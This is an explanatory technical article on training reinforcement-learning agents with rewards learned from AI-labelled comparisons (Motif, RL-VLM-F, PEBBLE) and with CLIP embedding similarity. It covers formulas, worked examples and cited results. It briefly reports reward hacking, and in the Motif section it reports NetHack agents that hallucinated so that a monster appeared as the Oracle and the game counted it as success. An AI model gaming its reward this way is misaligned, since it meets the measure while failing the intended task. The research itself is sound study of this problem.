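# Reward learning from AI-labelled comparisons, and how it compares with embedding-based rewards

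## Background: rewards learned from comparisons and rewards computed from embeddings

Reward learning from AI-labelled comparisons is a way to train a reinforcement-learning agent when nobody has written code that measures how well the agent is doing. A foundation model, which is a large neural network trained broadly on text or images, compares two examples of the agent's behaviour and picks the one closer to a stated goal. A much smaller network can learn from enough of these choices to score any behaviour, and the agent trains on those scores. An embedding-based reward also starts from a sentence describing the goal, but it uses no comparisons and scores each camera image by how closely its numerical representation, or embedding, matches that of the sentence. Most of the evidence on the two techniques comes from simulated robots, and it concerns which reward produces the more capable agent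 and how many mistakes by the foundation model the training can tolerate.

### Policies, rewards and why rewards are hard to write

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets back a number, the reward. The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its policy. Training changes the policy so that the agent collects a larger return, which is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones weighted down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

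$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

In a typical task from Meta-World, a widely used benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, a robot arm has to open a drawer. The observation is a list of 18 numbers describing the positions of the arm and the drawer. The action is a list of four numbers, three for where to move the gripper and one for opening or closing it. Only the reward function, the code that computes a reward for each situation, specifies that the drawer should end up open.

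A simple reward function for opening a drawer returns 1 when the drawer is open and 0 otherwise. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) trained agents on sparse rewards like this in Meta-World and in a simulated kitchen. When the arm reached the goal by chance, the agent quickly converged on the best policy. In many runs the arm never reached it, so every attempt received zero reward and the agent had nothing to learn from.

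Designers therefore add intermediate rewards, for instance for bringing the gripper closer to the handle. These dense rewards speed up learning, but a policy may maximise them without doing the job, a failure known as reward hacking. A milder mismatch occurs in Meta-World's own reward for sweeping a cube into a hole, which gives the arm reward for grasping the cube even though the task does not require it. In *RL-VLM-F*, agents trained on a foundation model's comparisons did better than agents trained on comparisons derived from this reward, and Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) suspect that the grasping term held the second group back.

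The problem is worse outside a simulator, where no program supplies the exact distance between gripper and handle. A reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that it is not clear how to construct one.

### Learning the reward from human comparisons

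People who cannot write such a function can often recognise a good attempt, and Christiano and colleagues built their method on this ability. They showed contractors two video clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Each clip shows a stretch of the agent's behaviour, called a segment. The contractor is called the labeller, and a pair of segments together with the labeller's answer is called a comparison.

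Three processes ran in parallel. The first trained the agent in its environment on rewards predicted by the current reward model, a neural network. The second picked pairs of segments from the agent's behaviour and sent them to the contractor. The third kept refitting the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far. With 700 human comparisons per task, agents on eight simulated robotics tasks performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were less consistent. The agent learned a good deal on most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert. For behaviours that had no reward function, the researchers gave the feedback themselves, and they trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour.

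Labellers make comparisons instead of giving marks out of ten because people turned out to be much more consistent at comparing. On the robotics tasks, comparisons also worked better than exact scores supplied by software, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much that a network had trouble predicting them.

The timing of the labels also mattered. When the researchers collected all comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward because it was never trained on the behaviour that appeared later. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long, repetitive volleys.

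### The Bradley-Terry model and the cross-entropy loss

A comparison contains no numbers, so the method needs a bridge from "this one is better" to a reward. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired contests. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the reward model's outputs over the two segments. The model sets the probability that the labeller prefers the first segment to

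$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Because only the difference matters, reward sums of 102 and 101 yield the same probability as sums of 2 and 1. Comparisons between segments of equal length therefore cannot determine the reward's zero point, so the researchers rescaled the rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training on them.

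To fit the reward model, one minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a single comparison is

$$L = -\left[\mu_1 \ln P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \ln P(2 \succ 1)\right].$$

Here μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 0 if the labeller chose the first segment, and the reverse if the labeller chose the second. The total loss is the sum of this expression over all comparisons.

Suppose the summed rewards are 2 for the first segment and 1 for the second. The predicted probability that the labeller prefers the first is e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. If the labeller did prefer the first, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the labeller preferred the second, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to R₁ − R₂ is P(1 ≻ 2) − μ₁, which is −0.27 in the first case and +0.73 in the second. A label that contradicts the reward model's current estimate therefore moves the estimate almost three times as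 far here as a label that confirms it. This helps when the estimate is wrong, but it also makes labelling errors more harmful.

Methods differ in how they handle ties. Christiano and colleagues set μ₁ = μ₂ = ½ when the contractor judged the segments equally good, which pushes the two sums closer together. They discarded the pair when the contractor could not compare the segments. Wang and colleagues discard every pair on which the labeller has no preference.

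### Foundation models as labellers, and embeddings as rewards

Contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds per answer, for a total of half an hour to five hours per experiment. Wang and colleagues replaced them with a vision-language model (VLM), a foundation model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. They used Gemini-Pro for most tasks and GPT-4V for one. The VLM received two images and a sentence stating the goal, and it answered "first", "second" or "no preference". Language models can do the same job when the environment is described in words. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments of this kind on text-based tasks. The formula and the loss stay the same, and the slow labeller still answers a limited number of queries while the small reward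 model scores every step.

Wang and colleagues reduced each segment to a single image. This suits tasks where one image shows progress, such as how far a drawer is open, but it loses any information that depends on motion. It probably also increases the number of comparisons needed, because Christiano and colleagues, using human labellers, would have needed significantly more comparisons of single frames to match their results with clips.

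An embedding is a list of numbers by which a neural network represents an image or a text. Models such as CLIP learn from captioned pictures to give a picture and a fitting description similar embeddings, so the cosine of the angle between the embedding of the current camera image and that of the goal sentence can serve directly as the reward, as Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. With *f* for the image encoder, *g* for the text encoder, *o* for the observation and *l* for the goal text, the reward is

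$$r(o) = \frac{f(o)\cdot g(l)}{\|f(o)\|\,\|g(l)\|}.$$

This method has no labeller and no reward model to fit.

### What "sample efficiency" can mean

In this field, "sample-efficient" may refer to savings in environment steps (the actions an agent takes while learning), in comparisons, which the query budget caps, or in hours and money. A method may reduce one of these without reducing the others. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, distinguish the amount of data an agent needs from the amount of computation, and note that an agent can often reduce one by using more of the other. Müller and Kudenko make this trade, using extra VLM computation to reduce environment steps. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the setting, since steps take little time in a fast simulator but are expensive on a physical robot.

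An experiment in *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the counts can diverge. The method selects pairs of images that the labeller can probably tell apart. It was compared with the random selection of *RL-VLM-F* on the drawer task, using the same VLM (InternVL3-78B) for both. To reach a success rate of 30%, random selection took 1,640 queries and 13.6 hours, and the selective method took 960 queries and 9.1 hours. It used 41% fewer queries but only 33% less time, because selecting pairs takes computing time. Environment steps also fell by 41%, but only because the schedule fixed 40 queries to every 10,000 steps. The saving almost disappears if only the comparisons that the VLM decided are counted, with 676 for the selective method and 729 for random selection. The VLM declined to choose on 56% of the random pairs and 30% of the selected ones, so most of the reduction in queries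 came from having fewer undecided pairs.

An embedding-based reward uses no comparisons and is quick to compute. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that feedback from embeddings takes under 0.009 seconds, while a query to Gemini 1.5 Pro takes about 5 seconds. These times don't measure how many environment steps an agent needs to learn the task, and an agent with a fast but misleading reward can act indefinitely without learning it.

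Cost was already a reason to keep these counts separate in 2017. Christiano and colleagues collected labels on less than 1% of their agent's interactions with the environment. For an Atari game, they estimated that labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and computing cost about $25, so free labels would have reduced the total by only a little more than half.

### Random and systematic label error

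Researchers check a labeller against ground-truth labels, which are the answers implied by the environment's own reward or by some measure of progress. The label error rate is the share of comparisons where the labeller's answer contradicts the ground-truth label. Müller and Kudenko exclude "no preference" answers from this calculation because those pairs are never passed to the reward model. A labeller can therefore have a low error rate even if it answers "no preference" for many pairs.

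The ground truth used to score a labeller depends on the researchers' choices. Müller and Kudenko describe a pair in which one image shows the object closer to its goal but out of the robot's grip, and the other shows it firmly gripped but farther from the goal. Either image could reasonably be preferred. They ranked images by the object's distance to the goal and used the gripper's distance to the object only to break ties, so a labeller that gave more weight to the grip would be marked wrong on this pair.

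Labellers with the same overall error rate can make different kinds of errors. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) describes a labeller by a function N(σ₁, σ₂), the probability that it reverses the correct answer for a given pair of segments. If N is the same for every pair, the error is random and does not depend on what the segments show. If N varies with the content, the error is systematic and recurs whenever similar pairs come up. More labels help against random error, because at a rate of 20%, for example, four in five answers about any kind of pair are still correct, but they do not help where a labeller gets one kind of pair wrong most of the time. In Meta-World's soccer task, for example, the goal sometimes hides most of the ball, and a VLM may overlook the ball each time.

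Christiano and colleagues allowed for random error only. They assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which turns the predicted probability P into 0.9P + 0.05. The prediction then stays between 0.05 and 0.95, so the loss from a single contradicting label can't exceed −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. Without the adjustment, that loss has no upper limit. The assumption fits a tired contractor better than a VLM, whose errors can depend on what the images show. *RoboReward* (2026), a benchmark built from recordings of real robots, covered 22 models and found large gaps in how well the leading VLMs judged different robot bodies and scenes.

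A preference for whichever image comes second is harder to classify as systematic or random error. Müller and Kudenko showed Ovis2, a VLM with 16 billion parameters, every pair in both orders, and it chose the second image between 81% and 94% of the time on four Meta-World tasks. The bias is systematic, but their training procedure draws the two images at random, so similar pairs get opposite labels, and the learned values drift towards zero instead of towards a wrong ranking. The effect on the reward model is therefore much like that of random error. If the procedure had always placed the later image second, the reward model would have learned from the same bias that later images are better.

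Random labelling errors can do more harm than systematic ones. Li and colleagues used a small VLM, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, to label comparisons for balancing a pole on a cart. The agent still learned, even though 46% of the labels were wrong, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Most of the mistakes were on pairs of nearly identical images, where the wrong order does little harm to the reward. When the researchers instead reversed the same share of correct labels at random, the policy failed completely, with a return of about −2,237 compared with −201.

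## How a foundation model's comparisons become a reward function

The Bradley-Terry model and the cross-entropy loss turn comparisons into a reward model, but a designer must still choose where the pairs come from, when the labeller sees them and what to do with the scores before an agent trains on them. Two systems, Motif and RL-VLM-F, take nearly opposite approaches. Motif labels a fixed collection of pairs once, before the agent starts to learn, while RL-VLM-F keeps labelling new pairs from the agent's own experience as it learns.

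### Motif: half a million pairs, labelled once

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) trained agents to play NetHack, a computer game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and collects items. About 10% to 20% of screens include a short message, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" These messages serve as captions, so a language model can compare two moments of play without seeing the screen or knowing which actions the player can take.

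To collect moments to compare, the researchers trained an existing NetHack agent ten times on the game's score, for a billion steps each time, and recorded 100 episodes after every 100 million steps. The recordings therefore cover both clumsy and competent play. They contain about ten million observations, from which the researchers drew 500,000 pairs.

The labeller was the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, prompted to act as a "helpful and honest judge" of NetHack play. For each pair, the model had to set out what it knew about the game and its goal, analyse the two messages, and finish with 1, 2 or None in a fixed format. One sentence in the prompt specified what to favour, by default a higher score, "for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs". A program then searched the reply for the answer. If it found none, it prompted the model once more,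 and it dropped the pair if the second attempt also failed. Most versions of the prompt produced an answer for around 90% of pairs.

In one published example, the first message mentions "a staircase up" and an orcish helmet, and the second reads "It's solid stone." Llama 2 chose the first, arguing that a staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon. The label was reasonable, but the argument was wrong because a staircase up leads the other way. The reward model is fitted only to the label, not to the argument.

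That reward model is a small convolutional network that reads a message character by character and outputs one number. Klissarov and colleagues rescaled the outputs to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then altered them twice more before giving them to the agent. For a message *m*, the agent receives

$$r_{\text{agent}}(m) = \begin{cases} r(m)\,/\,N(m)^3 & \text{if } r(m) \ge \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

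where *N(m)* counts how often the message has appeared in the current episode and the cut-off ε is the median of the reward model's outputs.

The cut-off is meant to remove noise, since an imperfect labeller produces many small, meaningless differences in reward. It also discards information. Messages about kicking the player's own kitten ranked near the bottom, but everything below the median is set to zero, so the agent is not penalised for the kick.

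Dividing by the cube of the count leaves agents little reward for repetition. The second appearance of a message brings an eighth of the original reward, and the tenth brings a thousandth. Other exponents and cut-offs made little difference to the results, but the method failed without the count. The language model had favoured messages about interacting with armour and weapons, which is useful in NetHack. The version used for the test had no actions for doing so, and the agents got stuck in endless loops trying.

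The agent then trains on this reward, either alone or added to the game's own reward, while the reward model stays fixed. Agents trained on Motif's reward alone reached a higher game score than agents trained directly on the score, and agents trained on both did better still. One likely reason is that the language model rewards steps that tend to lead to progress, such as opening a door. An agent trained only on the score has to learn that opening doors is useful.

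Changing the prompt's sentence about what to favour changes the agents' behaviour. A prompt favouring gold led agents to collect 106% more of it than a prompt with no such sentence, and one favouring combat led to 150% more kills. Small changes in wording can matter too. In the hardest task, the game gives a reward for finding the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Agents trained on this reward together with Motif's default one learned to kill a yellow mould, eat it and hallucinate. A nearby monster could then appear as the Oracle, and the game counted this as success. Rewording the prompt without really changing its meaning led agents to learn to go down the dungeon instead. The same rewording made no significant difference on the task of maximising the score.

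### RL-VLM-F: labelling while the agent learns

Motif needs recordings that already show good and bad play, and it got them from agents trained on the game's score. Someone who has no reward function for a task usually has no such recordings either. Wang and colleagues therefore let the agent supply its own material. On the Meta-World tasks, RL-VLM-F repeats the following cycle:

1. The agent acts for 4,000 steps while training on rewards from the current reward model, and the program saves the camera images.
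2. The program draws 40 pairs of images at random from all those saved so far and asks the VLM which image in each pair better achieves the goal.
3. The reward model trains on the accumulated labels.
4. The program recalculates the reward of every step in the agent's memory with the updated reward model.

Only the goal sentence in the prompt template changes between tasks, but whoever writes it still has some influence over the reward. For the drawer task, the sentence is "to open the drawer". For sweeping a cube into a hole, the project page of Wang and colleagues gives it as "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole". This wording gives the VLM a way to measure progress as well as a goal.

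The policy acts on the positions of the gripper and the objects, and only the reward model takes images as input. Wang and colleagues made the robot arm transparent in the images so that the VLM would base its comparisons on the object, and they started each attempt with the gripper close to the object. Starting close probably makes up for hiding the arm. When the arm isn't visible, the reward model cannot reward the gripper for approaching the handle, so the agent has to find the handle without that help.

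### A drawer pair from prompt to gradient step

Suppose the program samples one image of a closed drawer and one of the same drawer half open, and the goal is to open the drawer. The first prompt shows both images and asks what each contains and whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal. The VLM replies in free text, perhaps that the drawer is shut in Image 1 and partly pulled out in Image 2. The second prompt repeats the questions, adds this reply and asks for a number: 0 if Image 1 achieves the goal better, 1 if Image 2 does, and −1 if the reply is inconclusive or there is no difference. The correct answer for this pair is 1.

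The program stores the two images with their label. Suppose that the reward model is still poor and scores the closed drawer at 0.2 and the half-open one at −0.1. Each segment is a single image, so these outputs are already the sums R₁ and R₂, and the predicted probability that the labeller prefers the second image is

$$P(2 \succ 1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,0.2-(-0.1)}} = 0.426.$$

The loss is −ln 0.426 = 0.85. Its slope is +0.574 with respect to R₁ and −0.574 with respect to R₂, so gradient descent lowers the score of the closed drawer and raises that of the half-open one. A step of size 0.1 applied directly to the two scores would move them to 0.14 and −0.04, which removes more than a third of the gap. The real step changes the network's weights, which also determine the scores of all other images, so the scores of other half-open drawers will tend to rise too.

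### PEBBLE and the rescoring of stored experience

RL-VLM-F uses the training loop from *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which was designed to get more out of each answer from a human labeller. Christiano and colleagues had trained their agents with on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's behaviour and then discard that experience. PEBBLE uses an off-policy algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores past steps in a replay buffer and learns from each of them many times, so it needs fewer new steps in the environment.

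SAC trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return that follows from an action. For a stored step with reward *r* that led to state *s′*, the critic's target is roughly

$$y = r + \gamma V(s'),$$

where *V(s′)* is the current estimate of the return from *s′* onwards. (SAC also adds a bonus for varied actions.) The trouble is that *r* came from whichever version of the reward model was in use when the agent took the step. With a refit every 4,000 steps, a memory of 100,000 steps would contain rewards from 25 different versions, and the critic would be learning from numbers that contradict one another.

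On-policy algorithms avoid most of this problem because they discard old experience, but the agent must then keep collecting new steps. Lee and colleagues noticed that only the reward in a stored step goes out of date. The state, the action and the next state record what happened in the environment, so they stay valid when the reward model changes. PEBBLE therefore recomputes every stored reward with the new reward model after each refit. This takes some computation but no environment steps or new labels. In the drawer example, every stored step in which the drawer was half open immediately gets a higher reward, without the agent having to open the drawer again.

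Lee and colleagues tested rescoring on a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk, with 1,400 comparisons and ten runs per variant, and found that it improved performance significantly. A program labelled the comparisons using the true reward, so the test shows that rescoring works with a reward model that keeps changing. It doesn't show how well rescoring works when the reward model is fitted to wrong answers, which matters because rescoring spreads the model's errors across the whole memory as quickly as its improvements.

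Before the first comparison, PEBBLE also trains the agent for 10,000 steps on a reward for novelty, which is the logarithm of the distance between the current state and its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the states already visited. An untrained agent moves at random, and a labeller has little reason to prefer one clip of a robot twitching on the floor to another. The novelty reward gives the first pairs a wider range of behaviour. On the walking task, it improved both the speed of learning and the final result.

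Rescoring makes the stored rewards consistent with one another, but they still shift from one refit to the next. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, scored the same expert demonstration with reward models from steps 512,000 and 942,000 of training, and the scores differed substantially. They added a second network that compares the current image with one from a few steps earlier. Its reward is 1 for clear progress, −1 for clear regress and 0 otherwise, and its outputs for the demonstration changed much less. This network also helps when no ranking of single states can describe the task. In a small test world, the agent had to keep moving clockwise around a ring. Agents rewarded for individual positions failed, because such a reward makes some position the best place to stop. Agents rewarded for progress between positions succeeded.

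### Single images or longer segments

Lee and colleagues used 50-step segments for walking and running robots and 10-step segments for Meta-World. On the four-legged robot, longer segments worked better than single steps, which they attributed to the additional context. This is plausible for walking, since it is hard to judge from one frame of a stride whether the robot is moving well, but context matters less for a task like opening a drawer.

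Longer segments make it harder to work out which steps deserve the reward, a problem called credit assignment. The label applies to the sum of the rewards in a segment, so the loss has the same slope with respect to each step's reward. If the agent pulls the drawer open for 40 steps and then lets it slide back for ten, and this segment wins its comparison, the loss pushes up the rewards of all 50 steps equally. The reward model can learn to separate the good steps from the bad only from other comparisons, where such steps appear alongside different ones.

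Ni, Lu and Cai (2026), in *CoRe*, tried to keep the context of video without this drawback. They asked the VLM to choose between two videos and also to rate the importance of individual frames, and they added a penalty to the loss when the rewards within a segment were distributed differently from the ratings. With this penalty, the average correlation between learned reward and task progress over ten tasks rose from 0.56 to 0.77, and success at hammering in a nail rose from 12.7% to 49.3%. These figures are for the learned reward only, without the hand-codable terms that the full method adds.

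Whether VLMs label videos better than images is less clear. Ni and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on both:

| Pairs shown | Correct | Incorrect | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 51.5% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Single images | 41.6% | 15.6% | 42.8% |

Video mainly reduced the number of undecided pairs. When the VLM did choose, it was right 77% of the time with videos and 73% with images, a much smaller difference. The video prompt also includes images of the start and the goal, so the extra frames may not explain all of the gain.

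In the same year, Chen and colleagues used only single images because they considered VLMs less reliable with several images or video in visually complex environments. Their main test was Minecraft, whose scenes are far busier than a table with one drawer, so each position may be right for its own tasks. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a compromise that gives the VLM the first, middle and last frames of each segment. In preliminary experiments, one frame gave too little detail about the behaviour, and 30 frames made each query much slower.

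### Ties: discard them or split them

Motif and PEBBLE label a tie as half a preference for each option, as Christiano and colleagues did, whereas RL-VLM-F discards ties. With a half-and-half label, the slope of the loss is zero only when the two sums are equal.

Whether to discard a tied pair or give it a half-and-half label depends on what the tie indicates. If two images show the drawer open equally far, they should have equal rewards, and a half-and-half label trains the reward model to give them equal rewards. If the VLM cannot make out the drawer, the same label trains the model on an equality that may be false. The prompt in RL-VLM-F uses −1 for both cases, so discarding is safer. Ni and colleagues separate the two cases by letting the VLM answer "incomparable". They exclude those pairs from reward learning, and their label format still has a half-and-half option for pairs without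 a preference.

*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) argues that discarding pairs wastes queries, and that VLMs often label one attempt as better when the two are of similar quality, both good or both bad. The waste can be large, since Gemini 2.0 Flash gave no preference on 42.8% of the image pairs Ni and colleagues tested. Neither treatment of ties helps with the false preferences, because the reward model receives them as ordinary labels.

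Some ties have no effect even when a method keeps them. In 5% to 10% of Motif's pairs, the two messages are identical, often because both are empty, and the program marks these as ties without querying the language model. Motif's reward model takes only the message as input, so it gives both sides the same score and predicts a probability of exactly ½. The slope of the loss is then zero, so training on the pair doesn't change the reward model.

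### One prompt or two

RL-VLM-F makes two calls for each label, one for the analysis and one for the answer. The second call contains only text, so a text-only language model could handle it, but it can't use any detail that the written analysis left out. Wang and colleagues compared the two calls with a single prompt on four tasks (opening a drawer, moving a ball into a goal, sweeping a cube and straightening a rope), and the single prompt did worse on three.

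The result does not show that two calls are necessary. The single prompt contained the same questions as the two-stage version, but it ended with an instruction to reply with a single line containing the label. A VLM that follows this instruction never writes out its analysis, so the experiment may have measured the benefit of writing an analysis before answering. Motif gets both the analysis and the choice from one call by requesting the analysis before the choice.

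Müller and Kudenko also used one call. Their prompt asks the VLM to describe what the images have in common, then how they differ with respect to the goal, and to conclude with "the answer is" and the label. They accepted that this might lower accuracy, because they used the learned scores only to guide exploration alongside a true reward for success. Because the format required the closing phrase, they picked the smallest versions of two VLMs that still produced it reliably, which had 16 billion and 8 billion parameters.

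The VLM's instructions for a cluttered simulated kitchen also included much the same rule as the ground truth, which is to compare the state of the target object first and use the gripper's distance only to break ties. This removes some of the ambiguity in a phrase like "open the microwave door", but a person has to work out the rule, which is part of the reward design that the labeller was supposed to take over.

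### Three reward networks and a bounded output

Following PEBBLE, Wang and colleagues also trained an ensemble of three reward networks instead of one and passed each network's output through the tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1.

Lee and colleagues used three networks to make reward learning more stable. Networks trained separately on the same labels tend to agree on familiar images and differ on unfamiliar ones, so the errors of any one network matter less. The disagreement can also guide the choice of pairs. This worked better than choosing at random on the four-legged robot, but not on simpler walking and running tasks. RL-VLM-F chooses its pairs at random.

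When each segment is a single image, the tanh function also limits the loss from a wrong label. Two scores between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2, so the network cannot give a preference a probability above 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. The loss from a single wrong label therefore cannot exceed −ln 0.12, or about 2.1, compared with 3.0 in the method of Christiano and colleagues. With segments of 50 steps, the summed scores can differ by as much as 100, and the limit is too high to protect against wrong labels.

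## How embedding-based rewards work and where they err

Most of the work in Motif and RL-VLM-F goes into turning a labeller's answers into a reward. An embedding-based reward skips this stage, so its quality depends on what the encoders learned from captioned images.

### Contrastive training

CLIP's image encoder and text encoder train together on pictures and captions from the internet. Training raises the similarity between a picture and its own caption and lowers it for pictures and captions that don't belong together. As Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) explain in *LIV*, the standard loss for a caption *l* and its picture *o* is

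$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{S(o,l)}}{\operatorname{mean}_{o'}\, e^{S(o',l)}},$$

where *S* is the similarity of two embeddings and the mean runs over all pictures in the batch. With two pictures, this is the cross-entropy loss for a single comparison, apart from a constant. CLIP therefore learns from comparisons too, but mostly between unrelated pictures, such as a drawer and a dog. A batch seldom contains the same drawer open by five and by ten centimetres, so the encoders have little reason to learn the difference.

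The similarities also "concentrate in a narrow positive band", according to *ReCAST* (2026), a study that uses them to train image generators. Its lowest CLIP score was 0.26, on a scale from −1 to 1.

An agent trained on such scores gets a positive reward at every step, whatever it does. This can make a useless reward look good. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and an episode normally ends when the pole falls. The agent then learns to balance from any positive reward, because it collects more reward in longer episodes. Rocamonde and colleagues removed the early ending, so the agent could learn only from differences between the images.

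The training program embeds the goal sentence once, encodes stored camera images in batches, and passes the similarities to SAC or a similar algorithm as rewards. Because the encoders stay fixed, an image keeps the same reward throughout training, so PEBBLE's rescoring is unnecessary.

### Humanoid poses from one sentence

The main test of this method, which Rocamonde and colleagues call VLM-RM, used a simulated humanoid robot and prompts such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The researchers kept the first wording they tried for each pose. The trained robot succeeded in every attempt at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts and never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg. The researchers suspect that CLIP cannot distinguish crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing, and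 that a robot with round feet may be unable to balance on one leg.

An attempt counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the 100 steps. For each pose, one of the researchers judged 100 attempts by the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs. The percentages measure how often that policy succeeded, not how often training works.

Encoder size made a large difference. On the kneeling task, the three smaller encoders led to a success rate of 0% and the largest public CLIP model of the time to 100%. The reward itself improved more gradually. Rocamonde and colleagues measured its quality by the EPIC distance, which for a task with a clear goal state is

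$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between the CLIP reward and a person's yes-or-no judgement of whether an image shows the goal. This distance shrank steadily with encoder size, so it gave no sign of where the agent would start to succeed.

Realistic images mattered about as much. With the simulator's original colours, the robot knelt in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours for the robot and background raised this to 91%, and a better camera position then raised it to 100%. In MountainCar, where a car must climb a hill, agents failed with the default graphics but succeeded once the hill and car had textures. This is probably because the encoder learned mostly from photographs. The problem mainly affects simulators, since a real robot's camera already produces photographs.

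### A second sentence for the background

Much of a camera image is irrelevant to the goal. To reduce the influence of the irrelevant parts, Rocamonde and colleagues add a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". They call this goal-baseline regularisation.

Let **s**, **g** and **b** be the embeddings of the image, the goal sentence and the baseline sentence, all scaled to length 1. The cosine reward is then **s** · **g**, which equals 1 − ½‖**s** − **g**‖². Now draw a line through **b** and **g**, and split the difference between **s** and **g** into a part along the line, *d*∥, and a part at right angles to it, *d*⊥. The regularised reward is

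$$r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[d_\parallel^2 + (1-\alpha)^2 d_\perp^2\right].$$

With α = 0 this is the ordinary cosine reward. With α = 0.9, the part at right angles to the line between the two sentences keeps only 1% of its weight. With α = 1 it disappears, which is risky because that line may miss something important. On the kneeling task, regularisation brought the reward closer to human judgements, especially for small encoders. It didn't fix the three poses that had failed, and α values above 0.2 made the agents worse at them.

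Picking up an object takes several stages, whereas a pose is a single end state. In *RMTL*, Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026) trained a simulated arm to pick up a cube, using the regularised reward with α = 0.9, a newer and very large encoder, and more realistic graphics. When a single sentence described the whole task, the success rate was 0%. The reward was almost flat for much of each attempt because the early images look nothing like a gripper lifting a cube.

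Using separate sentences for approaching, aligning and grasping solved the task. The success rate reached 94% when a distance-based rule selected the current sentence, and about 98% when a small network did. The network was first trained to copy the rule, so both versions depend on a person to divide the task into stages and decide when each one ends.

### Videos, thresholds and retrained encoders

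Single images also leave out motion. *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead compares the goal sentence with a video of the whole attempt. Its video encoder learned from clips of people doing everyday activities. The encoder receives 32 frames from a 128-step attempt, and the agent gets the similarity as a single reward at the end. With this reward alone, agents learned to close a drawer, close a door and press a button in Meta-World. They performed very poorly when CLIP replaced the video encoder and scored only the last frame.

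On harder tasks, such as opening a tap, RoboCLIP's agents sometimes approached the object without finishing the job, and they also needed a recorded demonstration. The researchers also used the true reward to pick the best saved policy. A real application would have no true reward, so a person would have to watch the agent's progress. RoboCLIP and VLM-RM are still used as baselines, for example in *MVR* (2026), which points out that VLM-RM's original humanoid tasks were static.

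Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, turn the similarity into a yes-or-no reward. They compare the goal sentence with a list of other possible goals and compute

$$p = \frac{e^{\cos(o,l)/\tau}}{\sum_{l'} e^{\cos(o,l')/\tau}},$$

where the sum includes the goal itself. The agent receives a reward of 1 if *p* exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends at the first 1. A small temperature τ stretches CLIP's narrow range. Suppose the cosines are 0.28 for the goal and 0.25 and 0.24 for two alternatives. With τ = 0.01, *p* is 0.94.

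The reward therefore depends on which alternatives are on the list. For the task of opening a particular app on a phone, the other apps are sensible alternatives. But if the task is to open a drawer and "a half-open drawer" isn't on the list, a half-open drawer may well be scored as open.

Baumli and colleagues tested the method in a simulated house and on an emulated Android phone. As agents collected more of the CLIP-based reward, their true reward rose too. The two did not match exactly, but the researchers never saw one keep rising during training while the other fell. Larger encoders, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, gave more accurate rewards and better agents than encoders with 200 million. Goal text that described the result, such as "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android", worked better than the command "Open [TASK]", probably because captions describe pictures and rarely give orders.

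In LIV, Ma and colleagues changed the encoders themselves by further training CLIP on 90,000 captioned video segments of people working in kitchens. They added a loss term that uses the order of the frames, so that similarity to the goal tends to rise as a task progresses. The reward for a step is the increase in similarity from one image to the next, so an agent that stands still earns nothing, even in a promising position.

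The kitchen videos contain no robots, so the researchers also fine-tuned encoders on recordings from the robot's own environment. They then had a planning program choose actions by the resulting rewards, with these success rates:

| Encoder | Simulated kitchen | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0% | 18.2% |
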